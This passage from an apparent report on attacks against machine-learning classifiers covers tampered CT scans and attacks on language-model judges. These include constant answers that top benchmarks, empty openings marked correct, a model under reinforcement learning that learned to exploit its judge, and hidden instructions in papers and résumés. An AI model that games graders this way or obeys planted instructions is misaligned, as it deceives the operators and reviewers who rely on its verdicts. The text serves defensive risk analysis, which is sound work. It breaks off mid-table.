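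A clinician then compared the X-rays before and after the attack. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the test with many diseases. The attack may have changed what the other 26.2% of X-rays in that second test showed, in which case a classifier that changed its answer wasn't necessarily wrong. The clinician may also have read the images inconsistently. Pal and colleagues describe the check as an initial one and want several radiologists to repeat it.

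Adversarial training helped only a little. When altered images made up 75% of the training mix, one classifier's score under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below its 0.80 on unaltered X-rays.

Researchers have also begun to attack vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tested six of these models with a transfer attack, preparing the image changes on four freely available image models. They confined the changes to the background, away from the visible disease, and optimised them to draw the model's attention there. After one attack, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the scan as normal.

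The results from Ghosh and colleagues do not show clearly how often such an attack would succeed, because their score combines a language model's grade of how convincingly each diagnosis had changed with a measure of how closely the altered image resembled the original. The attack scored 0.67 against InternVL, an open general-purpose model, 0.41 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.34 against MedVLM-R1, a small medical model trained to reason before it answers. They conclude that reasoning models resist better. That may be true, but the models differ in many other ways, and the results for GPT-5 in the paper's text do not match those in its table. Ghosh and colleagues also allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

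Misleading captions can also fool these models. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's performance on medical images dropped significantly under attack, especially when the attack used captions. Writing a misleading caption requires no gradients or surrogate model, so far more people could probably do it than could craft an adversarial image. A version of the Aloe-Vision model trained to resist misleading input did better than the standard version on these tests and almost the same on ordinary ones. This is a more encouraging result than Pal and colleagues had with X-rays.

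### Tumours that radiologists also saw

If an alteration fools only the classifier, a doctor who examines the image may notice the wrong answer. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) got past this safeguard in *CT-GAN* by changing what CT scans of the lungs showed. These scans use X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture.

Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre, and a neural network fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. They trained one network on large nodules, the lumps that can indicate lung cancer, so it fills the gap with a tumour. They trained another on scans with only tiny, harmless nodules, so it replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds noise like that in the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. The process is automatic, so malware could run it inside a hospital's network.

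Mirsky and colleagues took 80 scans, added cancer to 30, removed it from 30 and left 20 unchanged. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read the scans without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers also gave the scans to a screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

| Scans | Radiologists gave the false diagnosis | Screening model gave the false diagnosis |
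|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |

On the 20 unaltered scans, the radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings and the model made none. Mirsky and colleagues report an average success rate of 95.8% for removal and say that the attack fooled the model completely, but their detailed results show that the model detected four of the 30 removals.

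The radiologists then learned about the attack and read 20 more scans, but most of the alterations still fooled them. For added cancers, Mirsky and colleagues give the rate as 60% in one place and 70% in another. For removed cancers, they give 87% and 90%. Cruder editing was much less effective. When the software pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans, the one radiologist who checked them recognised all ten as fakes, but also mistook three genuine scans for fakes.

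Hardening the screening model would not have solved this problem. Hardening trains a model to keep its answer when the changes to an image are too small to matter, but these changes added or removed a tumour. A classifier that reported an added tumour had correctly described the file it received, and a more accurate one might have been fooled even more often. The hospital needed to know whether the file had been altered since the scanner produced it. A digital signature added by the scanner could establish this. The standard file format for medical scans already had a place for one, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any PACS use it.

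With the hospital's permission, they also tested whether an outsider could reach the scans. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors of the radiology department, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. They could control the computer by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. The network sent the scans unencrypted, so the researchers could intercept and manipulate a scan of a medical dummy. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

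Possible motives include blackmail, sabotage of research and murder. In one scenario, someone adds a tumour to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws from an election.

### Changing the record instead

The stolen passwords support Raff and colleagues' objection that altering the medical record is easier than altering a scan unnoticed. An intruder who can log in as a doctor may be able to type in a false diagnosis. If hospital staff act on the written report without looking at the scan again, the intruder has no reason to alter the image.

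However, a false record can contradict the scan. A surgeon who looked at the scan before operating would find no tumour and might discover the mistake. If Mirsky and colleagues' software had added a tumour to the scan, a second radiologist would see it too. An attacker who expects a second opinion therefore has a reason to alter the scan, but the alteration must also fool people. Faint changes of the kind that Finlayson and colleagues tested would be no better than a false record, because the doctor would still read the scan correctly.

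The objection is weakest when software reviews insurance claims. The insurer asks for an image because it doesn't trust the written account, so a false record is not enough. The person who supplies the image also doesn't need to break into anything. Mirsky and colleagues describe how someone might take out disability insurance, stage a car accident, claim to be unable to work, and then add a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan. Patients sometimes carry their scans between hospitals on a disc, which would let them replace the files. The fraud injures nobody else, and the payout could be very large.

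An insurance claimant may have simpler options than an adversarial example, such as submitting a picture of someone else's injury. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinas, chest X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the claimant's earlier ones, or check whether the same body had already appeared in another claim. An altered picture of the claimant's own body would pass both checks. But if the insurer doesn't make them, someone else's picture is easier to use and would also convince a human reviewer.

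If the classifier reports melanoma but a doctor working for the insurer sees an ordinary mole, the insurer has grounds to question the claim. The dishonest dermatologist described by Finlayson and colleagues could avoid this by altering only borderline cases, on which specialists often disagree. The fraud would then be very hard to prove, but its scale would be limited by the number of borderline moles the clinic sees.

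A clinic has more reason than a single claimant to invest in a technical attack, because it can reuse the method and learns from every payment or refusal. In a hypothetical example, a clinic submits 1,000 claims a year for unnecessary procedures at $300 each. The insurer pays whenever its classifier finds disease, and the classifier wrongly finds disease in 10% of the clinic's unaltered images. The clinic collects $30,000 a year from these errors. If it could alter the other 900 images and get half of them accepted, it would collect another $135,000 a year.

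### Attacks compared with ordinary errors

The attacks on medical models described above were all experiments. In 2025, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known cases of attacks on machine learning, none of which involved a medical classifier. They wrote that health institutions "do not yet seem to suffer" from such attacks. In their view, criminals who target hospitals mainly use ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, because an adversarial attack would take more effort and bring less benefit. This is reasonable evidence about intruders in hospitals, but weaker evidence about insurance fraud, which may never be discovered if it succeeds.

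Ordinary errors, by contrast, are certain to happen, and are likely to be more frequent on images unlike those a model learned from. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) found critical weaknesses in vision-language models by using "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered images that mislead a model. A model may misread a scan of a patient with one kidney, for example, without anyone intending to deceive it. A blurred photograph or an unfamiliar type of scanner could cause the same problem, and protection against tampering would not prevent it.

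When attacks are rare, hardening a classifier can cause more errors than it prevents, as a rough calculation shows. Finlayson and colleagues' skin classifier was wrong on 12.4% of its unaltered test images. At that rate, a clinic that used it on 10,000 images a year would get 1,240 wrong answers. If someone altered one image in every 1,000 and always succeeded, the attacks would affect 10 images. Suppose hardening the model stopped all of these attacks but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point. It would prevent at most 10 wrong answers and cause about 100 new ones, some of them missed melanomas.

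If an insurer used the same classifier to review 10,000 claims, and dishonest clinics had altered the images in 5% of them, the insurer would face 500 attacks. Losing a percentage point of accuracy might then be worthwhile, provided that hardening the classifier stopped most of the attacks and that the insurer had a doctor review the honest claims it wrongly refused.

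## Language models used as graders, reviewers and screeners

Organisations use language models to grade essays, review research papers, shortlist job applicants and screen forum posts. The people who write these texts usually gain from a favourable verdict and, like spammers, choose every word of the input.

### From rubric to verdict

A generative judge receives a single text containing a rubric, then the submission, then a request for an answer in a fixed form, such as a number from 1 to 10. The operator describes the task and the standard in the rubric. Ordinary software extracts the score or verdict from the model's reply. If a decision depends on the score, the operator also sets a threshold. For example, a recruiter might read only the applications that score 7 or more.

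Some judges score one submission at a time, and others choose the better of two. A judge can also compare a submission with a reference answer that the operator knows to be right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this last arrangement as

J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}

where q is the question, a\* the reference answer and o the submitted response.

Unlike the spam filters of 2005, a generative judge has no list of word weights for an evader to work out, but it has learned from text in which good answers tend to be longer, more confident and better organised than bad ones. A writer can imitate these features without improving the content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 preferred the longer of two answers 68% of the time, Llama-3 70B 78% and people 64%. Much of the preference may therefore be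 reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more information. Claimed authority can matter too. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) warns that reviews written with language models can inherit a bias towards high-status authors or those from well-known institutions.

Misleading a model judge with padding, a confident tone or name-dropping is evasion, while hiding an instruction in the submission is prompt injection. The two are hard to separate in practice because the model receives the rubric and the submission as one text. If an essay contained both padding and a hidden instruction, an operator who saw only its high score could not tell which had caused it.

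### Constant answers that won benchmarks

Companies that develop language models want to rank high on public leaderboards because a high rank helps promote new models. Some leaderboards use a language model as the judge, since collecting enough human votes can take weeks or months. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question, could reach the top of three of these leaderboards.

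On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge picks the better of two answers to each of 805 instructions, one from the model under test and one from a version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto compares answers to 500 instructions in a similar way, and MT-Bench scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The judge in all three tests was a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Zheng and colleagues assumed that the evader could query the judge but could not see its parameters or the test questions.

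The researchers first tried persuasion, submitting the same answer to every question. Most of these answers consisted of text saying that the response was accurate and complete or deserved a high rating. Those with reported results on AlpacaEval won less than 1% of comparisons. A constant answer that imitated the layout of the judge's evaluation form worked much better. It directed the judge away from the real answers and towards a false question with blank answers, and it exploited the judge's tendency to choose the first of two equal answers. The researchers then added a prefix and improved it by making random changes, querying the judge and keeping those that made a win more likely.

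| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Null model, imitated form | Null model, imitated form and searched prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The AlpacaEval figures include a correction meant to stop models from exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The null model's answer was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

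Much of this success came from prompt injection, since the constant answer contained a command. The searched prefix is harder to classify because it was neither a readable command nor an argument. It made the most difference with Llama-3 judges, raising the share of comparisons won from less than 3% with the imitated form alone to about 95%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were worse at following instructions and therefore harder to mislead with a command.

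Keeping the exact wording of the evaluation form secret gave little protection. Prefixes developed on reworded versions of the form still won 92% of comparisons on the official one, with Llama-3 8B as the judge. A filter for improbable text, set so that it never blocked GPT-4's answers, did not catch answers that imitated the form.

Customers would quickly notice a null model, so no company could sell one, but a developer could add the same text to a real model's answers. When Zheng and colleagues did this with an older OpenAI model, its win rate also rose above 90%.

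### Trivial answers that judges marked correct

Zhao and colleagues accidentally found a simpler weakness while training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model practised on questions and received a reward whenever a judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked its answer correct. During one run, the model stopped solving the questions and began to produce stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). These announced a solution but gave none, yet the judge kept marking them correct. Nobody had tried to fool the judge, but training rewarded whatever it accepted, much as an advertiser who keeps the best-selling emails ends up with ones that pass spam filters.

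They then gave ten trivial responses to a range of judges, using five question sets ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. Some responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were a word or phrase that commonly introduces a solution. None contained an answer, so every YES was a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst rate for any response and question set |
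|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, trained on empty openings too | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in a school mathematics set, but to none in a set covering many subjects. An operator who tested it only on the second set would have concluded it was safe.

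*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative judges, traces such errors to judges that solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the submitted answer. Larger models do this more. A judge that has reached the reference answer itself may output YES even though the submission is empty. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference, Qwen2.5 72B's false positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and answers to such questions often can't be graded without the question.

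Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. The average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B version.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had a model write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined set. Its agreement with human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's. The new examples account for only part of the improvement, because training on the original 160,000 alone had already reduced the false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Specialised training doesn't always help, though. Two other judges trained specifically to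 check answers still averaged false positive rates of 9.7% and 14.3%.

The repair also covers only empty openings, which are easy to label as wrong. Someone who wants a higher mark will usually submit a real answer and try to make it look better than it is.

### Rewording a paper for an AI reviewer

Experiments show that newer models are vulnerable to this subtler approach. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested whether rewording a paper's abstract could improve its AI review without any change to the science. The strongest attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than 50% of the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. On a 10-point scale, it raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Both are smaller, cheaper models, so the gains may differ with the strongest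 ones.

A clearer abstract might deserve a slightly better presentation score, but the AI reviewers also raised their scores for soundness and significance. Those increases are harder to justify because the methods and results were the same.

Rewriting a 10-page paper this way took about five minutes and cost $1, and the author did not need to know which model would review it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a slower method in which the author repeatedly revises the paper's presentation using an AI reviewer's comments. This is a query attack that the conference can't limit, because the author can run the reviewer at home. The same overview cites a study in which rewriting raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. That study also found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, which probably helps an attack developed against one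 model work on another.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*. The text was white or microscopic, which hid it from human readers but not from a language model given the file.

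Lin searched for common phrases and found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three had instructions specifying which strengths to praise and which minor faults to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites or in published papers. He considered 18 a minimum, because authors could hide an instruction during review and delete it before making the paper public.

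A later case supports this suspicion. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research, found an instruction hidden in a preprint's figure, in tiny type of exactly the same colour as the graph. The journal version did not contain it. Retraction Watch also reports a hidden instruction in a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher has since retracted that paper.

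Authors had an obvious motive, since careers depend on publications. The practice apparently grew from a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested using hidden instructions to avoid harsh AI reviews. Lin noticed that many of the 18 papers used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea without much thought.

Other authors started hiding instructions in response to reviews that appeared to be AI-written. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) reports an interview with an author who received one. That reviewer recommended rejection and ignored follow-up questions, while the other two leaned towards acceptance, and the editors did not assign a replacement. One defence of hidden instructions is that they expose reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction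 that does not benefit the author, such as a request to review a completely different paper.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) agreed with Lin. In ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers called self-serving hidden instructions misconduct, even though the conference's 2025 rules prohibited reviewers from using language models. They compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but, with the conference about a week away, considered rejection too severe. Instead, they reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board.

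ICML's rules for 2026 are stricter. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers may reject every paper by an author who attempts prompt injection, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

In 2026 ICML also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid text in each paper asking any language model that read it to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. They searched the reviews for these phrases and found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

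### What hidden instructions did to reviews

The evidence on how well authors' instructions work is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one found in real preprints. The model's review was already very positive without the instruction, and with it the review still included negative points, which the instruction had said to leave out. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative or critical review.

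More careful attempts were more successful. Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about AI-written peer reviews, describes a test on 26 rejected papers and four commercial models, in which carefully written hidden text reliably changed the tone of the reviews. In ICML's trials shortly before its 2026 submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the organisers' hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

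Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at a 2025 AI conference were probably AI-generated. If those models followed an instruction hidden in a paper 80% of the time, the instruction would have about a 17% chance of affecting any one review and about a 42% chance of affecting at least one of three independent reviews.

The true figure is probably lower. ICML's instruction asked for two harmless phrases, and a model may be less likely to obey an instruction to praise a paper. Reviewers can also edit what the model writes, and one good review often isn't enough for acceptance. None of these tests shows that a hidden instruction changed a real decision.

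An author who hides an instruction in a paper risks losing every paper they submitted to the conference, and the evidence is easy to find. Brown found such instructions using only the search box of a PDF reader. Rewording an abstract is much less risky because it looks like ordinary editing. ICML's definition of prompt injection covers specially crafted text inserted to manipulate a language model, which might include a reworded abstract, but the organisers would struggle to prove the author's intent. A well-informed author who wanted to influence an AI reviewer would therefore probably choose evasion over prompt injection.

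Conference organisers also have the unusual problem that they do not run the model acting as judge. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot chooses the model and the rubric, so the organisers cannot harden either. ICML could only try to stop reviewers from using chatbots.

### Applications, essays, posts and internal files

Job applicants hid instructions to automated screeners in their résumés before researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the newer practice an obvious extension of the older one. In August 2026, Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page that a litigant without a lawyer had hidden instructions in court filings and hid more after being caught.

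| Text | Who gains from an error | What the author learns from an attempt | Simpler route to the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | Applicant | Usually only whether an interview follows | Inventing experience |
| Student essay | Student | The mark, often with comments | Having a language model write the essay |
| Forum post | Person posting | Whether the post appears, often within seconds | Posting elsewhere or using a new account |
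| Internal document for filing | Usually nobody | Usually nothing | None needed |

A job applicant has the most to gain from a single success and can prepare one résumé and send it to a hundred employers. But employers seldom explain a rejection, so the applicant can't easily improve the attack. Invented experience may also work better than a hidden instruction, because it can fool the interviewer as well as the software.

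Students gain less from fooling a grader on one essay, but they may know the rubric and can test drafts on a public model that resembles the school's grader. Many would find it easier to cheat by having a language model write the essay, which doesn't require the grader to make a mistake. Teachers have tried to catch this by adding invisible text to assignments, such as an instruction to include an irrelevant word.

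When a moderator blocks a post, the person who wrote it can change a few words and try again at once. Each success may be worth little, but each attempt takes little effort, and someone who wants to abuse a particular person may persist for days. This makes forum moderation most similar to spam filtering. Success rates measured on research papers and mathematics questions may not apply to posts, essays or résumés, because the texts and rubrics differ.

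When a company uses a language model to sort its own meeting notes by department, the employees who write the notes gain nothing if one goes to the wrong folder, so the company can usually accept the risk of evasion and concentrate on ordinary errors. This changes if the same software sorts expense claims into those an auditor will check and those the company will pay automatically, or if some documents come from outside. A supplier may have a reason to influence how the software classifies its invoice, and an old résumé in an archive may still contain an instruction that affects the next model used to summarise it.

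### Accusing an honest author

An operator who looks for manipulation will sometimes accuse the wrong person. In 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, followed ICML's example and hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed a hidden instruction after converting a paper into a Word document. He assumed that its authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online.

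The researchers who wrote that paper had done nothing wrong and could not have known what the reviewer had seen. Another researcher, Sara Atito, found the organisers' instruction in her own submission. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who drew the wrong conclusion without asking may have rejected other papers.

ICML took more care over its accusations against reviewers. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that their method would wrongly flag even one review written under the no-AI policy, and a person checked every flagged review. They did not use general detectors of AI-written text. But co-authors who had broken no rule still had papers rejected because of a review that someone else had written. Under the rule on prompt injection, a co-author who never saw the hidden text can also have a paper rejected.

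Employers and schools are less likely to have such precise evidence. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications, 100 of which contain hidden instructions. A detector that catches 90 of those but also flags 1% of honest applications would flag 99 honest applicants. They might include a security specialist who lists prompt injection as an area of expertise, or someone whose résumé template contains invisible text. If the company rejects everyone the detector flags, the honest applicants among them lose the chance of a job and probably never learn why.

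Someone can check an accusation of hidden text by opening the file and reading it. An accusation of evasive wording is much harder to settle, because an honest student may also write long, confident essays full of technical terms. Marking such essays down would penalise honest students for their style, while dishonest students could avoid the penalty by asking a language model for a plainer version.

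## Estimating how likely and how harmful evasion is

OWASP lists seven factors that affect how likely an attack is: the attacker's access, the risk of getting caught, the attacker's capabilities and budget, the system's susceptibility, motive, the number of potential attackers, and data on past incidents and attempts. It takes them from its own risk method and two others, the standard ISO/IEC 27005 and FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). Only motive and capability appear in all three. OWASP doesn't rank the factors or say what evidence would establish each one.

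### An order for the seven factors

An operator can save work by starting with questions that are easy to answer and might end the analysis. If nobody gains from a misclassification, it hardly matters how easily the model can be fooled. Researchers usually start with how easily it can be fooled. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) point out that existing evaluations focus on technical robustness and leave out where the model runs, what other systems it depends on and whether the attack is feasible.

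| Factor, in order | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Who gains from each kind of error, and how much? | Payment rules, prices, what each decision leads to |
| Access | Can those people supply or alter the input, and do they see the result? | System diagrams, query limits, whether the model is public |
| Number of attackers | How many people have both motive and access? | Customer numbers, past rates of fraud or abuse |
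| Capability | What would an attempt cost them in skill, time and money? | Available tools and services, a trial by staff |
| Susceptibility | How often does a realistic attempt work? | Tests of the whole system, using inputs that still serve the evader's purpose |
| Chance of being caught | Who would notice, how soon, and what would happen next? | Logs, planted test cases, past penalties |
| Incident data | Do known attempts fit the estimate? | Audits, complaints, reports from similar operators |

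Suppose an insurer pays $200 for a cracked phone screen whenever a classifier finds damage in the customer's photograph. Customers with undamaged phones would gain from a false positive, and they take the photographs themselves. The insurer handles 50,000 of these claims a year. When people reviewed the claims, they found 1% to 2% to be dishonest, which suggests 500 to 1,000 potential evaders. Anyone can edit a picture on a phone, and when staff test the classifier with faked pictures, 10% to 30% pass. If each evader tries once, the insurer can expect 50 to 300 wrong payments a year.

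The estimated success rate varies by a factor of three and the estimated number of evaders by a factor of two, so the insurer would learn more from testing more pictures than from studying old fraud cases.

Outsiders' access to AI systems varies widely. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Respondents gave outsiders enough access for a black-box evasion attack in 34.6% of cases and for a white-box attack in 4.1%. Asked how many queries an outsider could make, 36.5% answered none, about 16% fewer than 100, and about 16% an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by eight of the 11 black-box attacks that the researchers compared with these answers.

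A limit below 100 queries would therefore have stopped most of those attacks, unless the evader could open several accounts or prepare the input on a surrogate model. The respondents' knowledge of AI security did not correlate significantly with the number of queries they allowed. Whoever set a low limit may therefore not have had evasion in mind, and the limit may not stay low.

To measure how susceptible a system is, someone has to attack it. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) recommends red teaming, in which an independent security team tries to break the system by any available means. A red team can find out whether an attack works and roughly what resources it takes, but not whether an outsider would attempt it. Software from a reputable supplier still needs testing. Many of the security analysts that Kumar and colleagues interviewed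 assumed that popular machine-learning software already resisted such attacks.

A small test can also be falsely reassuring. If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If 50 faked photographs all fail, for example, the rate could still be as high as 6%.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can hide a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt works with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

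1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Attempts | q = 2% | q = 1% | q = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39% |

Halving the success rate per attempt from 2% to 1% only lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 87% to 63%. To lower that chance to 5%, the operator would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 2,000.

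The chance of at least one success matters when one success is enough to cause the harm, for example when an intruder needs to pass a locked door once or a competitor needs a single embarrassing mistake to publish. If each success does the same small amount of damage, the operator should care instead about the expected number of successes, *q* × *n*, and halving *q* halves the expected damage.

Attempts are often not independent. If a deterministic classifier rejects a picture once, it will reject the same file every time. Slightly different versions of the picture may also be rejected, because they share whatever caused the first rejection. In the extreme case, 2% of fakes always pass and the other 98% never do, so an evader with one fake has a 2% chance of success however often they submit it.

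Mamede and colleagues' deepfake detectors fell between the two extremes. If sixty attempts were independent and each had a 7% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded for about 99% of the fakes, but the actual figure was 64%. Leaving out the surrogates most similar to the target explains part of the gap, but attacks on some fakes probably also failed repeatedly.

Attempts can also build on each other. In a query attack, the attacker uses the model's answer to each input to choose the next one, so the hundredth attempt is much more likely to work than the first. Evaders can share what they learn, too. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one practitioner said that users had tried different comments to see what triggered the company's abuse and spam models, then shared their findings to help others get past them.

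The operator can cut a series of attempts short. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working and each failure has a 20% chance, *d*, of leading to a permanent ban. The chance that the evader succeeds before a ban is

q / (q + (1 − q)·d) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 9%

Without bans, persistence would make success almost certain. If the evader can open ten accounts, however, the chance rises from 9% to about 62%.

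A single success can do much more damage if the evader can reuse it. At a 2% success rate, finding an input that works takes 50 attempts on average. If the trick works for only one photograph, the operator makes one wrong decision. But a trick like the block of text that fooled Cylance's product works with many different inputs, and the evader can keep using it until the operator notices. Suppose a seller of counterfeit goods finds a reusable trick that fools an online marketplace's classifier, and posts 1,000 listings a day. If the marketplace takes three days to notice, that one trick leads to 3,000 wrong decisions. For reusable tricks, how quickly the operator detects and fixes the problem can matter more than the success rate.

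### What one wrong answer costs

An engineer told Kumar and colleagues that they did not expect any system to be immune from spoofing, but needed to know how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be. How bad the worst outcome would be depends on what the classifier's decision triggers, whether someone checks it, whether anyone can reverse it, and who bears the loss.

| | One unwanted email | One fraudulent payment | One missed tumour |
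|---|---|---|---|
| What follows | The message appears in an inbox | The bank sends the money | The patient goes without treatment |
| Can anyone reverse it? | The recipient deletes it | Only until the money is out of reach | Only if a later examination finds the tumour in time |
| Who might notice? | The recipient, at once | The account holder or an auditor, perhaps days later | A radiologist, if one reads the scan |
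| Who bears the loss? | The recipient | The bank or its customer | The patient |

If deleting an unwanted email takes five seconds, deleting 10,000 takes about 14 hours. This is a nuisance for the recipients but costs the operator almost nothing. A single fraudulent payment can cost more, and no number of deleted emails can sensibly be equated with a death. An operator should therefore record severe, irreversible harm separately, because averaging it over the years can make it look small when its probability is low.

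The same wrong answer can do more harm when someone caused it on purpose. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model should have refused. An ordinary borrower may repay it voluntarily or under a court order. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate, so the loss could be many times larger. An operator who uses the average harm from past errors to estimate the harm from an evasion will underestimate it.

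A human check helps only if it covers the error that the evader wants. Radiologists who read every scan may find a tumour that the classifier missed, but they won't see it if they read only the scans that the classifier flags. Similarly, a bank's staff may examine only the payments that its fraud model blocks, even though a fraudster is trying to get a payment approved.

An operator that counts only its own losses may miss much of the harm. OWASP tells operators to include indirect consequences such as reputational damage and regulatory penalties, but these usually follow only if someone discovers the error. A clinic may never hear of a patient who went elsewhere after a missed diagnosis. The harm to that patient belongs in the estimate whether or not the clinic also suffers a loss.

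To estimate financial losses, the operator can multiply the expected number of successful evasions by the share that no check catches in time and by the loss from each. The phone insurer expected 50 to 300 wrong payments of $200. If auditors catch a fifth of them and recover the money, the expected loss is between $8,000 and $48,000 a year, plus the cost of the audits.

### Eight "real-world" attacks

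Reports of past attacks can be used to check these estimates, but many supposedly real-world cases were experiments. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They dropped cases that had no other detailed source or involved no automated attack, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist posts. They added some well-known research papers that described their attacks as practical or real.

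By "real-world" they meant that someone had attacked a business, government or other organisation against its wishes and with malicious intent. They gave six reasons for doubting that a case met this standard or posed much of a risk:

- The attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.
- The defender could largely have prevented it with ordinary measures outside machine learning.
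- It took place in an academic setting with selected data and ignored the rest of the system.
- Academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.
- Outsiders revealed the weakness and the victim responded, so a criminal could have used it, but nobody has confirmed that one did.

| Case | Kind of attack | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
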